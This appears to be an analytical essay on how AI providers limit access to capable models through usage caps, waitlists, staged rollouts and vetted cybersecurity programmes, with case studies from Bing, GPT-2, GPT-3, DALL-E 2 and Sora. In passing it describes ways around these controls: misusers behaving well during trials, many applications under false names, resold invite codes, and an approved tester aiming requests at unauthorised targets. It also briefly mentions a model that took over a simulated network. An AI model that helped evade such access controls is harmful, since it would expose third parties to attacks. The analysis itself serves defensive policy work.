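The clearest case of a company capping use because of a model's behaviour is from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, was so unsettled by a conversation with it that he couldn't sleep afterwards. Microsoft said problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone".

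Microsoft responded with a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's notice to early users, says the company set the limit because very long chats can confuse the model. A chatbot normally bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one strange answer can lead to more. After five turns, Bing users had to clear the conversation and start again.

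The cap was well aimed, because it ended sessions long before the 15th question and Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Microsoft also noted that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but that figure understates how many chats the cap affected, because it also cut short many of moderate length.

Users soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft first raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as announced in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reports that the limits rose to 10 per session and 120 per day on 8 March, when a Microsoft executive cited steady progress on quality. By 25 March they were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).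 A session could now run past the 15 questions at which the trouble had started, so Microsoft must have been relying on its improvements to the system. The cap had given it a few weeks to make them, and premise 4 requires time to be used in this way.

Bing's problem was easier to control than most misuse because few users had a strong reason to get around the limit. Anyone who wanted to could start a new chat, but that also ended the long conversation that caused the trouble, whereas a distiller or scammer can start again without losing anything.

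### Capacity or safety?

Most caps have several purposes, and providers rarely say how much each one matters. Anthropic says its API limits exist "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". OpenAI says its limits protect against abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which mainly harms OpenAI and its other customers. But OpenAI also advises companies that build on its models to limit how much each of their own users can do, to prevent high-volume misuse, and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the limit. Such a review makes the cap more useful for safety, because a person looks at what the heavy user is doing.

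Google also gives mixed reasons for its caps. Its documentation mentions abuse, but *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that Google relies on usage tiers to manage total load and give customers fair access. The ten-minute spending limits are meant to protect customers from unexpected charges.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers. It said that some people were running its coding tool around the clock, which strained its servers, and that others were sharing or reselling accounts against its rules. A weekly limit frees computing power, and it also makes a shared account less valuable because everyone on it draws on the same allowance. It is therefore hard to tell from the limit itself whether Anthropic cared mostly about its servers or mostly about misuse.

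One way to tell why a company capped usage is to look at what makes it raise the cap. If the reason is limited computing power, the cap should rise when the company gets more of it or when a customer pays more. A cap set for safety should rise when the company has better safeguards or evidence that the risk is lower, as happened with Bing. Anthropic announced higher usage limits together with a deal for computing power from SpaceX, which suggests capacity was the main reason for the earlier limits.

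The same test helps with a rule from July 2026. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after the export controls, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they would need usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave no reason for the rule. Someone could easily take the cap for a precaution, because Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model on general release and the US government had just restricted it over hacking risks.

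Anthropic most likely set the cap to ration a model that was expensive to run, rather than to prevent misuse. Subscribers could get past the cap by paying, and half a weekly allowance is plenty for someone who wants help with a single attack. For protection against hacking, Anthropic relied on classifiers, including a new one that blocked the technique behind the controls in over 99% of cases. If the cap was meant for rationing, Anthropic could raise it as soon as it had enough computing power, even if the risk of misuse had not changed.

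## Waitlists and staged rollouts

A waitlist and a staged rollout can look the same from outside, because in both cases the number of users grows over weeks or months. The difference is that a provider running a staged rollout has decided what to measure and which results would make it pause or roll back access, while a provider running a plain waitlist admits the next batch when it has room.

A queue with no review and no stopping rule only delays access. If the provider admits 1,000 of the invented population of 10,000 applicants at the start of each week, about ten of the 100 who mean harm enter with each batch, and all 100 are in after nine weeks. The average wait is four and a half weeks, so misusers lose about 9% of their access over the first year. Honest users also lose about 9%, so the targetedness ratio is 1, the same as for a lottery.

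The delay can still be useful. If the provider fixes a serious fault in its filters after the fifth batch, half of the misusers never get to exploit it. The provider can also put defenders at the front of the queue, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

### Waiting as a price

When something is free or cheap and there isn't enough of it, people compete for it with their time. Barzel (1974) was among the first economists to analyse this, in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*. Alderman (1987) explains in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* that the wait works like a flexible price. The queue grows until enough people give up for the supply to meet the remaining demand. Someone who values a free good at $60 and an hour of their time at $20 will stand in line for up to three hours.

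Unlike money paid to a seller, time spent in a queue benefits nobody. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applies Barzel's idea to races in which thousands of Americans competed to claim plots of land. Data on more than 73,000 claims suggest that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, and that this effort offset some of what they gained from the land.

An online waitlist has no line to stand in. The applicant fills in a form and gets on with other things, so the cost is the trouble of applying plus whatever value the delay destroys. Call the value of immediate access *V*, the share of it that survives the wait *s*, and the trouble of applying *k*. A person applies when

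*V* × *s* > *k*

For a student whose essay is due on Friday, *s* is zero if the wait is longer than a week, but it is close to 1 for someone planning a fraud for next year.

### Does patience separate misusers from others?

Some institutions impose such burdens on purpose. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that serves no other purpose. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care. Suppose that one person would gain 100 units of welfare from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units would leave the first person 89 units better off and the second 1 unit worse off. Only the first will apply, so the government doesn't need to know beforehand who would gain more.

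An ordeal screens out impostors only if it burdens them substantially more than the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a rule under which Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for certain care only in hospital. Most people who are seriously ill would choose the hospital anyway, so the rule burdens them little while deterring people with lesser needs. But it also applied to a little girl with a brain inflammation who preferred to be at home, until President Reagan had it waived for her.

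The people who gain most from a welfare benefit are usually the ones it is meant for, but the person who gains most from a dual-use capability may be a criminal. If a ransomware gang would gain 100 units from a model and the volunteer who maintains a free software library would gain 10, the same ordeal keeps out the volunteer and lets in the gang. Even in welfare policy, an ordeal can improve or worsen targeting. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* points out that time spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's welfare more. Similarly, a large company can give an application form to an employee, while a student has to find an evening to fill it in. The form has also become a weaker ordeal, since a language model can now write a plausible application in seconds.

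A wait should work best against people who act on impulse. Many of those who asked Grok to undress women were replying to a photo they had just seen, and a week's delay would probably have put off a good share of them. A delay would have done little against people who plan. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), expected staged release to affect mainly misusers with low or middling skills and resources. OpenAI was more worried about well-resourced groups with a "long-term agenda", which are also hard to observe. Such groups can plan around a delay of a few months, which may be long enough for an honest start-up to run out of money.

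Some misusers can also shorten their wait by applying under many names. If a provider picks 1,000 applications a week at random from a pool of 100,000, a person who applies once has a 1% chance of getting in that week, while someone who applies under 50 names has a chance of about 40%.

So willingness to wait distinguishes casual misusers from determined ones much better than it distinguishes misusers from everyone else. That may be enough for nuisance uses. For serious attacks, a waitlist fails premise 2 for nearly the same reason a price does, and its value depends on what the provider learns while people wait.

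### How much a harmless trial proves

Suppose *n* people use a capability and none of them does any harm. If each has the same chance *r* of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the solution of

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

For any *n* above about 30, this gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn surgeons. Several published series of keyhole operations had reported no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have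 been as high as 4 in 1,000 or, in the smallest, 12 in 100.

The same calculation shows how little a small first stage can establish about a product with a mass market:

| Users so far, none harmful | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful users that rate would mean among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

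Tesla faces the same problem with miles driven instead of users.

The bound is the worst rate that the trial can't rule out, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use it in later decisions to be cautious may decide badly. They recommend starting from what is already known. For example, suppose a provider found 10 misusers among 100,000 users of a similar earlier model, and treats those users as if they had used the new one. Its estimate is then 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 harmless users of the new model, the estimate falls only to 1 in 10,100. The provider has learned almost nothing new about rare misuse from the trial, though it may have learned a lot about common problems.

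### Why the bound fails for misuse

The rule of three assumes that later users will resemble the early ones, but providers usually choose early users who are deliberately different. Trusted testers are researchers, artists, business customers and friends of the staff. If a thousand of them cause no harm, that bounds the harm rate among people like them, but it is very weak evidence about strangers who sign up after a public launch.

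Misusers can also change their behavior in response to the trial, whereas surgical complications don't depend on whether anyone is counting them. A criminal who gets early access has a good reason to behave until the provider relaxes its checks. Others will still be working out how to misuse the system when the trial ends.

Users also influence one another, so their actions aren't independent. When one person finds a harmful use and posts it, thousands can copy it within hours. On X, the number of images Grok posted in nine days rose fourteenfold after Musk shared his bikini picture. A trial of any size that ended the week before would have given a badly wrong forecast.

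Providers also don't see all the harm. If a provider notices one harmful user in ten, the bound becomes 30/*n*, and a clean record from 1,000 users is consistent with a harm rate of up to about 3%. Scams and hacking cause harm on someone else's computer, so the provider may never hear of it.

The last difficulty is that a provider can learn from harm only after some has happened. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would do serious damage. There is a 37% chance that a first stage of 1,000 users would include no such user. A second stage of 10,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, but if the provider reviews the results only at the end, it will find about ten cases. That is tolerable if the harm is offensive pictures, because the provider can close the accounts and improve the filter, but it would be unacceptable if the model helps people make biological weapons, since a single case could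 kill thousands. For harms of that kind, a provider needs evidence from tests before release, which a staged rollout can add to but not replace.

### GPT-2: stages on a calendar

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release of a language model in 2019. GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text, so it released four versions in stages, from the fewest parameters to the most. Research partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

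| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The stages limited how capable a model people could get, but anyone could download each version on the day it came out. OpenAI could therefore stop releasing new versions at any stage, but it could not recall the ones it had already released.

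OpenAI gathered evidence through four partner universities and institutes, which studied how persuasive the model's text was, whether extremists could use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It didn't say which findings would be bad enough to change the plan.

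In November OpenAI published the largest model, together with a detector for its text, although the results were mixed. The last increase in size had raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for the release. But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. The detector also caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, and OpenAI had written in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

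OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak reassurance, because it couldn't see what people did with the files they had downloaded. It had mostly watched for public discussion of misuse, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule so that other developers would have a complete test case to study. It therefore timed the final step more by its plan than by evidence or competition. By then the wait offered very little protection, since anyone who wanted a large language model could get one elsewhere.

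Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also staged the release of a model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent behind GPT-2's staged release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that somebody had to create them. The staged release was useful as a rehearsal, but as a safeguard it had no clear rule for when to halt the rollout and no way to withdraw a model already released.

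### GPT-3: a waitlist that taught its owner something

OpenAI kept the weights of the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. From June 2020 it gave developers access through an API, but they had to apply. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants described their background and their reasons on a form. Tens of thousands of people were soon waiting. OpenAI admitted developers in batches and monitored what they did. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform and the models were producing 4.5 billion words a day.

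The best evidence that the slow start was useful is that it exposed mistakes in OpenAI's expectations. The company had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says OpenAI stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tested longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular could be the greater danger.

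Testing before release probably wouldn't have produced these findings, because OpenAI would have tested for the misuse it expected. The findings concern common, fairly mild misuse, the kind a trial with many users can detect. They don't show that GPT-3 was safe from rare and serious misuse.

OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021 and said that progress with safeguards had made this possible. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2021) mentions models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, monitoring, and the review of customers' applications before they went live. OpenAI had partly replaced screening developers before they got access with reviewing their finished products, which let it see what it was approving.

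Evidence probably influenced the pace more here than in any of the other three releases. The waitlist lasted 17 months, OpenAI changed its rules in response to what it saw, and removing the waitlist opened an already large service to more people instead of suddenly multiplying its users. Still, OpenAI published no threshold that the safeguards had to meet, and it had an obvious commercial interest in more customers. Outsiders can't tell whether worse evidence would have kept the waitlist in place for another year.

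### DALL-E 2: a thousand a week, then a million invitations

In April 2022, OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures, to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. Connections seem to have helped some people get in early. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes how its writer received an invitation from someone at OpenAI after musing publicly about what he might do with the system.

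*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), published on 18 May, gave figures from the first month. Users had made over 3 million images. Automatic checks or other users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations, or fewer than 1.5 in every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist and hoped to admit them faster as it gained confidence in its safety system.

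This comes closer than the other cases to a proper staged rollout, because OpenAI tied how quickly it admitted users to a measured result. But the early users were a chosen group, and OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic images containing faces. The low measured rate was therefore little evidence of what the public would do without that request.

On 20 July, nine weeks later, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks. At the May rate of invitations, that would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI said it had improved its filters and now rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It also began charging $15 for about 460 images beyond a free monthly allowance. By September, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images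 a day, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). If people had downloaded or shared all of those images and the May rate of violations still held, up to 300 violations a day would have reached users.

The safety work was real, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI went from admitting up to 1,000 people a week in May to an average of well over 100,000 a week between late July and September. In the same September announcement, OpenAI says the new pricing enabled it to take on over a million users, so money for computing power was one constraint. Rivals were another likely reason. In June, a developer released a miniature imitation of DALL-E that anyone could use (Tech Brew, 2022). VentureBeat noted that the image generator Midjourney opened to the public in mid-July and that Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, followed in August. OpenAI doesn't mention any of them in its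 explanations, and the timing alone can't prove that they made OpenAI expand access. But as these alternatives spread, the waitlist would have stopped fewer people from making such images and lost OpenAI more customers. OpenAI set the pace of admissions based on evidence until May or June, and after that probably based on competition and revenue.

### Sora: invitations for sale

OpenAI used invitations again when it launched Sora, a social app for AI-generated video, on 30 September 2025. Users could put themselves and consenting friends into realistic scenes. The app opened first in the United States and Canada. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that heavy users of the older Sora model and subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan would be admitted first, followed by subscribers to cheaper plans and eventually everyone else. Each new user also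 received invitation codes to pass on to friends.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the Sora 2 invitations. The *Sora 2 system card* presents them as a safety measure, part of an "iterative deployment" in which the company would learn from how people used the model. The launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), says they were meant "to make sure you come in with your friends". It also warns that the limits on free use depended on the available computing power.

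Invite codes are a poor way to keep a trial small if each new user receives more of them. In 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*, the reporter bought a code for $12, opened an account and immediately received four more. If one user brought in four people with those codes, and each of them did the same, the tenth round alone would bring in over a million people. Resellers could also sell three of the four codes, use the last to open another account with four new codes, and repeat, earning $36 per round at $12 a code.

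404 Media found Sora invite codes listed by about 20 sellers on eBay, and 30 more listings had ended in sales. Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* reports prices of $10 to $45, although OpenAI prohibited unauthorised sales. A friend who invites a newcomer may know whether that person is likely to cause trouble, but a stranger selling a code does not. Anyone willing to buy a code could skip the queue by paying a reseller a small fee.

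Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025), so its invitation system didn't give OpenAI a small group to study.

eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes how users filled the app within days with videos of well-known cartoon characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants as a dictator. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters. OpenAI had learned quickly, but it made this change while the app was spreading fast, and it could have foreseen the complaint. A trial with a few thousand users would have revealed the same problem with far fewer videos in circulation.

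On 29 October OpenAI let people in four countries join Sora without a code, for a "limited time only". It cited no safety result to justify this, and a temporary opening looks more like a sales promotion than a step in a rollout. Less than a week later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) described the new Android version as invite-only again. By then, The Decoder (2025) reported, OpenAI was calling the service's costs "completely unsustainable" and had started selling extra videos.

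The drive for users and the shortage of computing power therefore explain the pace of Sora's rollout better than safety evidence does, and they also explain why it ended. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to scarce computing power and growing competition from Anthropic and Google, though AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recalls that Sora had also raised alarm about deepfakes.

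## Access for vetted users

A provider that vets its users collects facts about each applicant before deciding whether to grant access, whereas one that relies on invitation codes can admit people it knows nothing about. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both built standing vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

### From chosen testers to published criteria

Providers used to give access to people they already trusted. OpenAI chose the four institutions that studied GPT-2 and the first 200 or so users of DALL-E 2, and outsiders had no way of knowing how to qualify. Choosing by hand is quick and works well when a provider needs a few dozen careful testers, but it works badly when thousands of people have a legitimate use for a capability, because the provider has heard of only a few of them.

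OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted version of its services for biology. Institutions need a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and security controls. Institutions can see what kinds of indicators count, but not what level they must reach to qualify.

As models got better at hacking, providers blocked more cybersecurity requests, including those of honest engineers, which created demand for a standing access programme. OpenAI responded with a pilot, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026). Individuals who passed an automated identity check could do more security work without interruption. Teams that wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only upper level.

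Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in mid-April. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says the program was originally free, had a single level and covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked one researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. That is enough time to check a name and a few links, but probably not much more.

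### Two designs in April 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, followed the older method on a larger scale. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It published no detailed criteria, and the only application route it advertised was for people who maintain open-source software.

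A week later, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as strong identity checks, and did not think anyone should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying no one "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

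Vetting can admit misusers or exclude legitimate users, and each design accepts more of one error to reduce the other. A provider that chooses about 50 well-known organisations will admit very few misusers but exclude nearly every legitimate user. This can still be worthwhile at first, because a few dozen companies write much of the software that everyone else runs, so protecting their code protects many people who never get access. A provider that admits anyone who passes an identity check reaches hospital security teams and freelance researchers directly, but also admits more people who mean harm.

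The two companies' access policies were more alike in practice than their public statements suggested. OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model, for a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, while Anthropic was about to take applications from anyone who needed fewer blocks on its weaker models. Both therefore had an open lower tier and a closed upper one. Two days after widening its programme, OpenAI named 17 participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were already Glasswing partners. When OpenAI restricted its next specialised model too, TechCrunch ran the headline "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too", as quoted by AppSec Santa.

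The two companies differed mainly in which model they restricted to vetted users. Anthropic restricted its strongest model, while OpenAI restricted a variant of GPT-5.4, a model that ordinary customers could already use with standard safeguards.

### How far they have converged

Anthropic has since widened access, adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries in June. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that applicants to the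 CVP would get Mythos models as well. Anthropic made this change on 6 October, when it merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Individuals can now apply for the lowest tier.

OpenAI, by contrast, has narrowed access, at least at its highest level. In May it described three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and a specialised model for a small group. In August it renamed the two upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, after the security terms for defenders (blue teams) and people who attack a system with its owner's permission (red teams). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said that both were available to approved individuals and organisations. OpenAI now takes applications for Red only from businesses, although a few individuals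 have access as an exception. It also now requires Red access for reduced refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI argued in April for clear and objective access criteria, but Anthropic now publishes the more exact list. OpenAI tells applicants that it may ask about their organisation, its security capabilities, the work they plan and anything else it needs to verify them. OpenAI also has to judge whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is hard to do without picking some winners.

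### Anthropic's programme, step by step

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules since the October relaunch, including some later changes. Applicants start by choosing a tier:

- **Defense Access** covers the daily work of a security team, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a way in.
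- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that move money between banks. It also covers research into the most severe attack techniques.

Any of them requires a paid plan. An organisation applies once, through an owner or administrator, and individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

Anthropic then checks who is applying. A person shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude, and confirm that they follow certain account-security rules.

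For Defense Access, that is all. A Red Team applicant also has to prove that attacking systems with permission is its regular business, and the proof depends on what kind of organisation it is. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name. It could be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

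- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a client reference, test report or work contract from the last 12 months, with confidential details removed

A company's in-house red team applying for access must document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report. The team must also give its name, leader and approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report as well. Government red teams answer similar questions about themselves and their work.

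Specialized applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power station does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into the Specialized tier.

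Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it during the review, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In an earlier version of the same page, from October, Anthropic promised every applicant an answer or a request for more information within seven business days. The change suggests that Anthropic found most Defense applications easy to decide and many of the others hard.

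Once an organisation is approved, its administrator decides which employees get access, without asking Anthropic about each one. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, including administrators. These users must all come from the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, which gives administrators a reason to keep the list short.

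No tier permits everything. Anthropic bans the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. The last ban will mostly miss users who conceal their purpose.

Approval also covers only an organisation's own security. A firm that wants to use Claude for its customers must apply again for each service or product, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff run the model and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Without these restrictions, one approved firm could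 pass the model on to thousands of unvetted people. Escape, whose platform consists entirely of offensive security tools, accordingly describes its CVP access as being for research.

### Daybreak beside it

| Tier | Main work | Who may apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVP Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
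| Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking repairs | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | None stated | None stated |
| CVP Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled research into flaws | Businesses | None stated | None stated |
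| CVP Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Specialized Access is GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation needs separate approval to use this model, even if it already has Daybreak Red. OpenAI has not described a government role in that approval.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower tiers look similar but come with different models. Anthropic gives every tier its most capable model, Mythos 5.2, and varies what the model will do. For Blue users, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models.

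OpenAI also bars its members from giving customers access to Daybreak or building it into customer-facing products. It directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

### Three applicants

An independent bug hunter, a two-person testing firm and a bank show how the rules work out.

The bug hunter finds flaws in other companies' software and collects the bounties those companies offer for them. To apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, she needs a paid plan, a passport and a phone, and a link to her public bounty profile would help. If all goes well, she gets access in two days. Anthropic treats bounty hunting as her own work as long as she does it independently and follows each programme's rules, so she needs no second approval. She can use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real. But some flaws are hard to prove without a working exploit, and exploit development is reserved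 for the Red Team tier, which is closed to her however good her record is.

A user can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue. If approved, she gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network. She would probably find Anthropic's offer more useful, because it gives her Anthropic's strongest model within the limits of her tier.

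The testing firm has two partners who break into clients' networks under contract. A recent CVE credit in the firm's own name is enough evidence for Red Team Access. Without one, both partners must hold certificates, and the firm must be at least a year old and have recent proof of work for a client. It also has to confirm that it runs background checks, which means the two partners check each other. Then, because all of its work is for clients, it needs approval as a managed service. If the firm waits until it has Red Team Access to apply for that approval, the two reviews take at least three weeks when both meet their target times.

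OpenAI requires less written documentation, but its rules are less clear. A registered business can apply for Daybreak Red, and members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. A test the partners run themselves for a consenting client seems to qualify. But OpenAI also forbids "customer-facing workflows", so a cautious firm would ask which rule applies before signing a contract that depends on the answer.

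The bank has a red team of 40 people. Its annual report describes its security programme, and its testers have certificates. It may also need to show that it is listed in its sector's registry, because Anthropic asks this of critical infrastructure operators. The paperwork might take one employee a day or two. The red team and ten administrators would use 50 of the bank's 75 Red Team Access places, and any number of its other security staff could have Defense Access. If the bank hired outside testers, their firm would have to apply separately. A few of the bank's own people might qualify for Specialized Access, but only if they test something like an interbank payment system and Red Team Access still blocks their work.

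The bank's administrator would apply to OpenAI once for the whole organisation and could then ask for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI knows this kind of applicant well, since several large banks were among the 17 organisations it named in April.

Of the three, the small firm has the most trouble relative to its size. The bank has more to prove, but it already keeps nearly all the documents for other reasons.

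### What vetting can establish

A photo ID and a live selfie tie an account to a real person if the document is genuine. A registration number shows that a company exists, and control of its accounts and email addresses suggests that the applicant works there. A CVE credit or a certificate shows that someone else has recognised the applicant's work. Anthropic prefers records that it can look up and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, because applicants can write or edit those themselves.

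This makes vetting much better targeted than a price or a queue. A ransomware gang can afford the tokens and can wait a month. To get Red Team Access by the small-firm route, it would need a company at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of a client. It might be able to buy or steal these, but that would be much harder than it is for a real testing firm, which already has them. Vetting therefore supports premise 2 better than the other four limits do, at least where legitimate users have a record to show. It is hard to tell a gifted student with no certificates from a gang member.

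Other parts of the application rely on the organisation's word that it checks its employees' backgrounds and that someone approves each test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A check at admission can establish only who the user is, because the target and the authorisation change with every job. A tester hired to attack one hospital's network could send the model nearly the same requests about another hospital that had not agreed to a test.

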